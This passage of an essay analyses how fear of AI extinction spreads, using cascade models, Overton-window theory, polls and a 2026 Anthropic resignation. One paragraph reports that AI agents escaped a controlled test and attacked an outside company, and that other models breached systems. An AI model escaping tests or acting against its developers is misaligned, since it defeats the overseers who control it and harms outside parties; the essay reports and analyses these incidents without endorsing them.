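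Not all such figures are just reputational signals. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo publicly revised his probabilities after the July letter, became more optimistic, and warned that they were only guesses. An estimate looks more like a belief when the speaker revises it in response to news, sometimes in a way that makes them sound less dramatic.

Hiring adds a further incentive. When recruits tell Amodei they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he believes those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but warns that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety work whether or not they care about it, so its rivals could be responding to enthusiasm that was partly for show.

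### How to measure sincerity

Researchers can estimate how many people misstate a sensitive view without finding out who they are. In a *list experiment*, they split a sample in half at random. The first half sees, say, four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them, not which. The second half does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "I believe AI is likely to wipe out humanity". If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference implies that about 30% hold the sensitive belief. If 40% of a comparable sample affirmed it when asked directly, social pressure would seem to be leading some people to overstate their fear. If only 20% did, that would suggest some people were hiding it.

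The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about nine points either way, compared with roughly two for a direct question to all 2,000. A study of that size could detect a large distortion but would miss a five-point one.

Political scientists have used the method to study Russian support for the war in Ukraine and attitudes to immigrants in Japan. Both studies appear in the *'preference falsification' directory* of the essayist Gwern, which lists none on fear of AI. Such a study may exist, but none is well known, so claims that much or little of the public's fear is insincere remain guesses.

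A simpler test would compare named with anonymous answers. An AI company could ask a random half of its staff for their views by name and the other half anonymously, and the difference between the two halves' answers would estimate the effect of reputation. The July letter is not such a test, because its signatories chose whether to be named and people who disagreed had nothing to sign.

Researchers could also make answers cost money, for instance by letting survey respondents donate part of their fee to a group that campaigns for slower AI or to one that campaigns for faster AI. These choices are harder to fake than opinions, but also harder to interpret. A person who fears AI may keep the money because she thinks campaigning is hopeless, just as an engineer who fears AI may keep working on it.

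## Cascades: how one warning spreads and another does not

The speakers in Kuran's model look at how many people already hold a view before they state their own. Each speaker also changes that number for the next one, so a small early difference can determine whether a warning disappears or reaches a hundred million screens. Three models of this process give different reasons why people follow one another, and the reason affects how much we can learn from a wave of alarm.

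### Copying people who may know better

In an *information cascade*, people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models a queue of people who each decide whether to adopt something. Here, that can be the belief that AI is dangerous, which is initially as likely to be true as false. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, that points to the truth with probability *p*. She sees the choices of everyone ahead of her but not their signals. If her signal and the evidence from earlier choices balance exactly, she tosses a coin.

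Let *p* be 0.7. The first person follows his signal and is right 70% of the time. The second can work out the first person's signal from his choice. If her signal agrees with it, she makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and she tosses the coin. A third person who sees two matching choices will copy them even when his own signal points the other way, because together they outweigh it. The fourth person therefore learns nothing about the third person's signal from his choice and faces the same situation he did, as does everyone after her.

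After the first two people there are three possibilities:

- both are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595
- both are wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195
- they disagree, with probability 0.21.

If the two people in a pair disagree, their choices cancel and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that a cascade eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or about 25%, however many people join. Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, only slightly more often. If 101 people instead disclosed their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

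The same arithmetic makes cascades fragile. A million people in a cascade have acted on little more evidence than the first two provided, so one public announcement as reliable as a single private signal is enough to make people whose own evidence contradicts the cascade act on that evidence again. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, reviewed the later theory and likewise found that information aggregates poorly, decisions are inaccurate and mass behaviour is fragile.

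In real debates, unlike in the queue, people also exchange reasons. When someone explains why she fears AI, her listeners can judge the evidence for themselves, as in the example of the 101 people. The debate moves closer to a cascade when people only repeat someone else's probability of doom.

### Waiting for company

People may also hold back because acting alone is dangerous. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each member of a crowd a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagined a crowd of 100 people, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 then joins in. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

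Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and one disturbed troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. He warned against inferring what individuals want from what the group does.

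The general rule is *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t* and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when the share who have joined equals the share whose threshold is at or below that level.

A single missing person matters less if people are a little unpredictable. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the strict thresholds with probabilities. At one noise level, somebody who normally waits for two rioters has about a 45% chance of joining when there is only one, and somebody who waits for three has about a 40% chance, so the gap that stopped Granovetter's second riot no longer stops it. In their simulations, a small amount of individual randomness made the outcome much easier to predict from what the group wanted. It could also start a cascade in a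 group that had no natural instigator.

Warning publicly about AI, like joining a riot, feels safer when others are doing it too. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone would act as soon as one other person did. Nobody acts, because nobody goes first, even though the group cares more about the outcome than Granovetter's rioters did. In the same way, a profession full of frightened people could stay quiet for years. Outsiders would then underestimate their fear, and a sudden outburst might show how frightened they had been.

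In an information cascade, people stop acting on their private evidence, so outsiders can't learn it from what they do. A threshold cascade can instead reveal beliefs that people already held. Someone who hears 50 researchers announce that they are afraid would need to know which process produced the announcements before deciding how much the other 49 add to the first.

### Repetition, activists and the press

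Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, added the *availability heuristic* to these mechanisms. This is people's habit of judging how likely an event is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In an *availability cascade*, a belief seems more plausible the more often people repeat it in public. Some repeat it because they think others know better, and some because they want approval or fear disapproval. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, which leads more people to believe or repeat the claim.

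Reassurance also becomes scarcer as a warning spreads. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a sceptical resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built near buried chemical waste that became a national scandal in the late 1970s. At first she can share her doubts with neighbours and read similar ones in the newspapers. As the story grows, she meets fewer people who agree with her, begins to wonder what she has missed, and finally joins in the alarm, which leaves the remaining doubters with one fewer ally.

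Activists, companies and officials who understand this process can try to start it. Kuran and Sunstein call them *availability entrepreneurs*. These entrepreneurs draw attention to a striking case and link it to a remembered disaster, for example by calling a toxic spill "a new Love Canal". Journalists often rely on material that such groups supply, and a congressional hearing gives a group a public platform and the press another story. Kuran and Sunstein think most of these entrepreneurs more or less believe their own claims, partly because everyone around them seems to.

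An availability cascade can also do good. Kuran and Sunstein describe a society where global warming is serious but people who say so are treated as fanatics. Believers then keep quiet, and it takes a campaigner to break the silence. They add that the same process can dampen concern about grave dangers and lead to many deaths. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, note that availability can lead people to overreact to a danger they can easily picture or to neglect one they cannot. Nobody can recall an example of AI causing human extinction, so for most of AI's history this bias would have led people to fear that danger too little.

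### The Coxon resignation and the earlier ones

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces his claim that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. If that is right, many people in the industry seemed to be waiting for others to voice their fears publicly first.

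Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also publicly supported Coxon's account. Benton called it "broadly accurate", according to the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

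Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*) and published his essay on slowing frontier AI development. The following week, Ursula von der Leyen joined the calls for a pause in her annual speech, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

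Coxon's posts had drawn more than 100 million views by 10 September, according to Lichtenberg, and 169 million three days later, by paddo's count. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, when he said safety culture had lost out to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that the world was "in peril", his post reached about 1 million views in 48 hours. These figures are a poor measure of how many people saw the posts, because X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, and they cover different periods. But these measurement problems can't explain a 28-fold difference between Coxon and Leike.

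Coxon's claim was easier to repeat and picture than Leike's. Coxon said that everyone might die and gave a date, while in the sentence Lichtenberg quotes, Leike complains about priorities at one company. Lichtenberg exaggerates in calling the two posts "nearly identical". Seniority does not explain why Coxon's warning spread further, since Leike had led a research team, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, was far better known than Coxon.

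Coxon had also given up money. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that most researchers who had left big AI companies over similar worries had stayed for years and cashed out their shares first, though it adds that Coxon still held stock from his time at OpenAI. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, and it gave listeners a sound reason to take him more seriously than an executive, but it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

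Coxon's caveats seem to have spread less widely than his warning. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes the line about extinction as the one that spread. Yet Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. He also told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. People who saw only the headline were copying his conclusion without the evidence and limits that came with it, which is the condition under which information cascades go wrong.

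Hubinger's reply fits the threshold model better. He already worked on the problem, so he did not need to infer the danger from a colleague's resignation. He said he was stating what he and others at Anthropic believed, and Coxon's post may only have made that easier to say. An information cascade is more likely among senators, since few have their own evidence about superintelligence. They also had to consider voters, many of whom were already angry about AI.

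### Four explanations and their predictions

The episode's size could be due to a cascade, the real incidents of the summer, the growing capabilities of AI or resentment of data centres. More than one of these could have contributed, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | When fear should rise | Who should change their mind | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Suddenly, after 8 September | People who saw the warnings and had little information of their own | Fear spreads with repetition and may collapse on contrary news |
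| Incidents | From July, when AI agents broke into outside systems | People who followed the incidents, whatever their politics | Fear rises with each new incident and fades slowly without one |
| Capability growth | Gradually, over years | People who use or follow AI | Fear lasts while progress continues |
| Data centres | From February or March 2026 | Opponents of local building, in both parties | General hostility lasts while bills and building sites do |

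Hostility to data centres was well established before Coxon wrote. Lichtenberg reports that three independent trackers, Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, found that opinion turned in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In two other polls, opposition to a local data centre had reached at least 71%, higher than opposition to a local nuclear plant. Local resistance blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it.

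This gave politicians a reason to respond to Coxon that they lacked in 2023, when data centres were not yet a political issue. It also fits the poor reception of Sharma's warning, which came just as opinion was turning. But people can object to higher electricity bills without fearing extinction. In ABC's October poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres, as The Pulse of NH reports, and a third saw a high risk of extinction. Roughly half or more of the opponents therefore did not see a high risk.

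The incidents gave people a better reason to believe Coxon's claim. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models. Coxon called such events "warning shots". They did not show that AI could kill everyone, but they were new evidence for one step in the argument, that AI systems could act against their developers' wishes. Anyone who became more worried because of them was therefore learning and not just imitating others.

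Neither the incidents nor the data centres can explain why the outburst came in September. Both were in the news by late July, when the "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared, and Lichtenberg finds no political response to the letter that matched the response to Coxon. Faster capability growth doesn't explain the timing either, since models hardly changed in six weeks. It also doesn't explain why Sharma attracted less attention than Leike, who had resigned nearly two years earlier, when models were far weaker.

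The letter was collective and cautious, whereas Coxon told a personal story and named a date. Wording may therefore explain much of the difference, and luck probably explains some of it. Macy and Evtushenko cite an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) in which separate groups of listeners rated the same unknown songs and could see what earlier listeners in their group had chosen. Different songs rose to the top in different groups. The same could be true of posts on X, where the algorithm's timing or an early share by a large account can matter a great deal.

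These explanations are largely compatible. The public was already hostile to AI companies and had a recent attack to point to, so it contained many people with low thresholds. Some warning was likely to catch on, and chance helped determine which one. On this account, the outburst of 2026 was fairly predictable, but Coxon's role in it was much less so.

### Opinion before and after September

Coxon does not seem to have persuaded the public that AI could destroy humanity, because a majority already said so beforehand. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, eleven months earlier, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% thought that AI would probably escape human control.

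A stricter count gives a lower baseline. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% called extinction from AI likely. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but ranked other issues above AI. If there was a cascade in September, it had more room to raise AI's importance to voters than to convince them that extinction was likely.

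Polls that repeated the same question show little sign of a sudden change in opinion. The Straits Times notes that the share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who saw AI's effect on society as negative reached its highest level since March in the weeks after Coxon's post. However, the three-point rise from August could be chance.

Other polls suggest a larger change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) concluded from a survey of 18–21 September that worry was growing fast, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reached a similar conclusion in Britain after that month's warnings. These findings are compatible with the nearly flat Reuters series if people who were already concerned became more so. They could also reflect a longer rise already under way. Gallup (2026) figures that predate Coxon's post show that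 the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs had grown from 73% to 79% in a year.

In the longest comparable poll series on extinction, concern also began rising before September. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov found concern rising again during 2025. That gradual increase favours the explanations based on capability growth and accumulating experience over those based on Coxon's actions.

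Capability growth less easily explains why concern rose among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same advances and could read about the same incidents. Resentment of data centres does not predict such a split either, because it crosses party lines.

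Kuran and Sunstein's *local* cascades can explain a political split, because a belief can spread within a group whose members mostly hear from each other without spreading beyond it. But the polling cannot distinguish this from a response to party leaders or from liberals' distrust of an administration that favours fast development. The split also depends on the question asked. In Politico's September poll, according to The Blaze, 17% on both the right and the left thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. CBS News found that views did not closely follow party.

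*AI scares and changing public beliefs* (2023), a post on an online forum, had warned of this kind of split three years earlier, saying that forceful argument could divide the public as it had over climate change. The post welcomed future scares as chances to change the public debate, provided that people working on AI safety did not become fear-mongers. Its author fits Kuran and Sunstein's description of a sincere availability entrepreneur. The post also noted that beliefs about AI did not yet follow tribal lines, which it described as an opportunity. That opportunity seems to have narrowed since, at least among liberals and conservatives.

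Evidence from abroad also counts against an explanation that relies on American data centres alone. Politico and Public First polled six countries, and in each of them more than half of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Digi24 reports that the share was close to two-thirds in the United States, Canada, Britain and France. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Without similar polls from before September, these figures can't show what Coxon changed, but they make an exclusively American cause unlikely.

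In an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Nearly all of them had cut back rather than stopped. People who feel they ought to use AI less may well say that they do, so usage records would be more convincing. In the American survey of October 2025, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so evidently many people feared AI but kept using it.

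By October there was no sign of the collapse that a pure information cascade would allow, but one month is a short test and there was little increase to reverse. The sudden change in September was mainly in who spoke and who listened. The best way to find out whether this attention changed beliefs would be to interview the same people before and after such an event and compare those who had seen the warnings with those who had not.

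### Reach, truth and deference

A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. In the example with signals that are right 70% of the time, an observer who sees the first two people agree should raise her confidence from 50% to about 75%. It should still be 75% after a million more have joined, because they add no information. The growth of Coxon's audience from 1 million to 169 million likewise gave nobody a new reason to believe or doubt him. In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen, writing as pmarca, argues that the size of a cascade doesn't indicate how important its topic is. By the same reasoning, the years when few people talked about AI and extinction were not evidence that the topic was unimportant.

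View counts cannot show whether the warning spread from person to person. A few very large accounts and a television interview could produce the same total as millions of users each persuading a friend. Researchers could distinguish these cases with time-stamped records of who shared the post and whose shares they had already seen. No well-known study has done this for Coxon's thread or for earlier warnings about AI, so people who call the episode a cascade are relying mainly on its speed and size.

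The views of Coxon's colleagues are better evidence than his audience, but how much better depends on whether they reached them independently. Suppose three researchers, each right 70% of the time, agree that a danger is real. If they judged separately, an observer who began at 50% should be 93% confident. If two of them deferred to the third, she should be only 70% confident. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all worked on safety at the same company, so their agreement probably falls between these cases.

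Coxon's account suggests that ideas circulate quickly at Anthropic. He told *Wired* that colleagues commonly spoke of "crunch time" and shared a consensus that the next year or two would decide humanity's fate. Such a consensus could come from seeing the same unpublished results or from hearing the same phrase every day. Kuran and Sunstein describe an anti-nuclear activist who is passionately convinced partly because all her friends are. Friends' views could also partly explain why a safety researcher fears AI or why an engineer finds the subject ridiculous.

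Estimates of doom have not converged across the field, however. If everyone deferred to the same few people, the split that Soares described, between those who say 2–20% and those who say 90% or more, should not have lasted. Two separate circles, each deferring to its own authorities, could still produce that split. To measure deference, someone could ask researchers privately for their estimates and reasons, show them their colleagues' figures without any arguments, and ask again. Those who changed their estimates a lot would be responding to the people rather than the evidence.

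There are few good measurements of this kind, and most of the evidence is anecdotal. The 2023 forum post describes a conversation with a friend who had worked at DeepMind and thought that people worried about extinction resembled a cult that had talked itself into something absurd. The author suspected that many experts dismissed the risk to protect their field or a comfortable view of the world. Their first discussion went badly. In the second, they explained their reasons more patiently and found that they disagreed mainly about timing. The friend accepted that AI might one day be dangerous, but thought the danger was about 30 years away, if it ever came.

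## The Overton window and beliefs about what others believe

Someone who changes her mind about AI in a private conversation still has to decide whether to say so in public. Politicians can lose an election over that decision. The *Overton window* is the range of positions that people can state in politics at a given time without serious consequences.

Joseph Overton was a senior vice-president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025), he developed the idea in the mid-1990s to explain to possible donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on laws could influence policy. He arranged the options on an issue, such as education, along a line from the least government interference to the most. At any moment only one stretch of the line was politically safe, and research and publicity could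 help move it. His colleagues named the window after him when he died in 2003.

In Overton's theory, politicians mostly follow the window rather than move it, though commentators now often credit a politician with shifting it by saying something outrageous. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes the Center's view that the window generally moves when ideas change in society, not among politicians. Lehman (2010), the Center's president, wrote that politicians "will ultimately follow". Drunk driving is the sort of example the Center favours. Americans were lenient about it until Candace Lightner, whose daughter had died in a crash, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980. After decades of campaigning, every state has tough penalties, and a politician who proposed weakening them would be very unpopular.

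This theory was convenient for a think tank that was raising money. It is also hard to test, because nobody knows where the edge of the window is until someone crosses it and either suffers for it or doesn't. A position can also enter the window because people are wrong about the facts. The Mackinac Center's *Ever wonder how politicians choose which policies they’ll support?* gives the example of the Iraq war, which gained support from the false belief that weapons of mass destruction would be found there.

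### A majority that thinks it is a minority

The Mackinac Center explains elsewhere that politicians are bound by what is popular, "or at least their sense of it". A legislator has to work out what voters want from polls, letters, newspapers and whatever people are willing to say to her. Her conclusion is a *second-order belief*, a belief about what other people believe. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases where many members of a group share a mistaken belief about what most of the group thinks.

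A position can then stay outside the window even though most voters hold it. Supporters take one another's silence for disagreement and keep quiet to avoid trouble, which strengthens the impression that few people agree.

Suppose 60% of a state's voters want AI slowed. Supporters guess that 50% of the state agrees with them, and opponents guess that 30% does. The average guess is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42%, and a senator who makes the same guess will think that slowing AI would lose her votes. The 18-point gap between 60% and 42% measures pluralistic ignorance. The 20-point gap between the two camps' guesses reflects a different error, *false consensus*, the tendency to assume that others think as we do. The two errors can easily occur together, as they do here, where supporters guess higher than opponents but still 10 points too low.

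### Climate policy and future generations

The best measurements come from climate policy. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults what share of the country was worried about climate change and what share supported each of four major policies. They compared the guesses with national polls from the same year that used the same survey company and described the policies in the same words, so a flattering description should have raised both the guesses and the support in the polls.

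| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax, with the money returned through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Support the Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |

Depending on the question, 79% to 88% of respondents guessed too low. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points below Democrats', which is consistent with false consensus, but Democrats too thought each majority was a minority. People's guesses about their own state were no more accurate than their guesses about the country.

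Some of this underestimation could be an artefact, because someone who has no idea of a percentage tends to say something near 50%, which is too low when the truth is 66% or 80%. Many respondents did answer about 50%, but another large group answered about 25%, and the averages were all well below half, so guessing the midpoint cannot be the whole explanation. The error is also not limited to Americans. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, which draws on 3,653 adults in 11 countries, also found that people underestimate how many others believe in human-caused climate change.

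Congressional staffers, whose jobs depend on knowing public opinion, make the same mistake. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) used six surveys from 2014 to 2016, including one of 106 staffers, mostly chiefs of staff and policy advisers. The staffers underestimated how many Americans wanted the government to regulate carbon dioxide, whether or not they wanted it themselves. The sample is small, and staffers who respond to academics' emails may not be typical.

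Mildenberger and Tingley also tested the effect of correcting people's beliefs. They told a random part of a national sample of Americans that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. This raised support for the 2014 US-China climate agreement by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect is small and may not be due to conformity. Americans could reasonably like the agreement more because China is more likely to keep its side if its public takes the problem seriously. A similar correction might matter for AI, since a common objection to slowing down is that China would carry on.

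Concern for future generations is closer to existential risk. Law and Syropoulos (2025), in *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations*, found that Americans underestimate each other's concern. Law, Syropoulos and two colleagues ran eight preregistered studies, with a total of 6,464 participants, on measures to protect future generations. In a national sample of 1,000 adults, about 70% or more supported each of 20 measures, which ranged from reviews of how new laws will affect later generations to a compulsory retirement age of 75 for federal judges. A second national sample of 1,000 guessed the level of support, and their average guesses were 28 to 46 percentage points too low.

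In the last of these studies, 796 people guessed the support for ten measures, and about half of them then saw charts of the real figures. Among those who saw the charts, the average guess rose from 52% to 76%. Their own support averaged 5.03 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.71 among the others. The researchers also tested a philosophical argument, which asked participants to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and consider whether it mattered if a child cut herself on it in a century rather than next week. The argument raised support for protective measures in one online sample, by rather less than the charts did, and had no clear effect in a national sample. The experiments used different lists of measures, so the comparison is rough, but information about other people's opinions seems to have raised support at least as much as the argument did.

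These results probably overstate both public support and the effect of the charts. The researchers chose the 20 measures because they were the most popular of 50 in a pilot study, and the ten because people most misjudged how popular they were. Hardly anyone opposes honest accounting of money spent on future generations, and the questions didn't mention costs. Participants also gave their own opinions soon after seeing the charts, so the study cannot show whether the effect lasts.

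Correcting people's beliefs about what others believe doesn't necessarily make opinion less distorted. It may free people to say what they already thought, or it may lead them to copy the majority, which changes their private opinions without teaching them anything about the policy. These participants were answering a research questionnaire, where they had little reason to hide their views, so some of them were probably copying.

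### The missing measurement for AI

No well-known survey has compared Americans' or their legislators' guesses about how many people fear extinction from AI with the actual figure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI, but that survey, like those of local officials, didn't measure what respondents believed others thought. The nearest attempt may be a study in which 150 people ranked several existential risks and estimated how others would judge them, but that sample is too small to represent a country. The claim that Americans underestimate one another's fear of AI is therefore inferred by analogy with climate change.

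The analogy with climate change could fail. If people who don't know tend to guess near 50%, they should underestimate the 62% of voters who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control, and overestimate the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll. Headlines about majorities who fear the end of humanity would increase that overestimate. Opponents of climate policy also spent years and a lot of money making scientists look more divided than they were. In AI, some of the field's most famous scientists warn of extinction, so the public may overestimate how many of their colleagues agree. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers "suggests not".

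A legislator who stays quiet about AI risk may still understand her voters very well. In 2026, most voters who thought extinction from AI was likely ranked other issues above it, so she could know how frightened they were and sensibly decide to talk about grocery prices instead.

### Plain speech and moderation

Campaigners have argued for years about whether to work within the Overton window or ignore it. In a 2023 post, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author identified only as Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They had met many people who privately thought that all progress towards AGI should stop, but who publicly backed something milder because they expected to lose influence otherwise. They define lying to include hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, even if every sentence is true.

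Leahy and Gabe complain that when they asked politicians and investors to support a halt, they often heard that most AI safety experts disagreed with them. The experts' public statements gave that impression because many had endorsed *responsible scaling policies*, under which a company keeps building larger models but promises to stop if tests reveal dangers it cannot handle. Leahy and Gabe argue that people who feel trapped by the Overton window are the ones keeping it in place.

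Several people objected in the comments. One pointed out that a campaigner for fewer nuclear weapons isn't lying if she doesn't add that world peace would be even better. Another defended people who promote AI regulation by talking about AI-designed bioweapons, although they worry more about AI taking over. This commenter argued that these people do fear bioweapons, that leaving things out is normal in politics, and that they would be lying only if they played down the risk of a takeover when asked about it directly.

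The most interesting objection is that moderate proposals may not conceal anything. One critic gave rough estimates of the probability of catastrophe:

- 35% as things stood
- 25% if the US president ordered a pause in scaling up AI models in 2024
- 5% with a good regulator and laws that required something like responsible scaling policies
- 3% with a worldwide halt of ten years or more that included computer hardware.

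For someone with these beliefs, regulation achieves almost everything that a worldwide halt would and is far easier to get. Leahy and Gabe would be wrong to infer that such a person secretly shares their goal. Still, the critic agreed that people should usually state their ideal policy as well as the one they are pushing for. That seems right, because it takes only a sentence or two and listeners will otherwise assume that the policy someone is pushing for is their ideal.

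In 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, described how the omissions come about. Around ten civil-society groups that privately took catastrophic risk seriously drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most had already signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. Yet their text named no risk, not even hacking, because the groups feared that an official who disagreed with one example would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. Its head admits that CeSIA had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional.

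Each group had a defensible reason for its caution, but together they left officials unable to tell a worried organisation from an indifferent one. CeSIA's staff also reviewed 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found that almost none discussed existential risk. An official who read them all could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone was concerned about it.

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that blunt speech also works better. He recalls a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The exchange illustrates pluralistic ignorance, but it is a single anecdote from a campaigner.

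His main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The response surprised a friend of his who had helped draft SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required AI companies to report on safety. The friend said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window.

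The two had disagreed about that bill. Soares had wanted it to mention extinction openly and include stronger powers. After the governor vetoed it, the friend concluded that an even milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that its mildness had made the bill look suspicious, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He accepts that the veto fits both theories. The friend notes that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might have failed in 2023.

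The endorsements are weak evidence about legislation. Praising a book commits the reader to very little, and many of the endorsements came through personal connections. Most of the elected officials Soares approached declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so publicly. This suggests that they still expected a penalty for praising it publicly, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

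Advocates can have good reasons, other than cowardice, to moderate their message. An adviser whom officials consider eccentric may lose the chance to influence the rules they are writing. Coalitions also need wording that people with different fears can accept, as the organisers of the July 2026 employees' letter understood. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised the public for long. A stark message can also come to signal party loyalty. Liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, while conservatives have not, and a bill that only one side can support is easy to block.

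Some of this concerns manner more than content. In the comments on Soares's post, one reader warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener has never considered it, because she will feel the speaker thinks she is stupid. Soares agrees that a speaker should be polite, and he would happily tell a senator that the two of them need not agree about extinction to work together on other things. He objects to hiding the main worry, or calling the danger tiny but worth attention when one believes it is large. The moderates have little to say against him on that narrower point. Their strongest arguments are about which policy to ask for first, and a campaigner can ask for a modest policy while being honest about why she wants it.

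### Stigma as a policy

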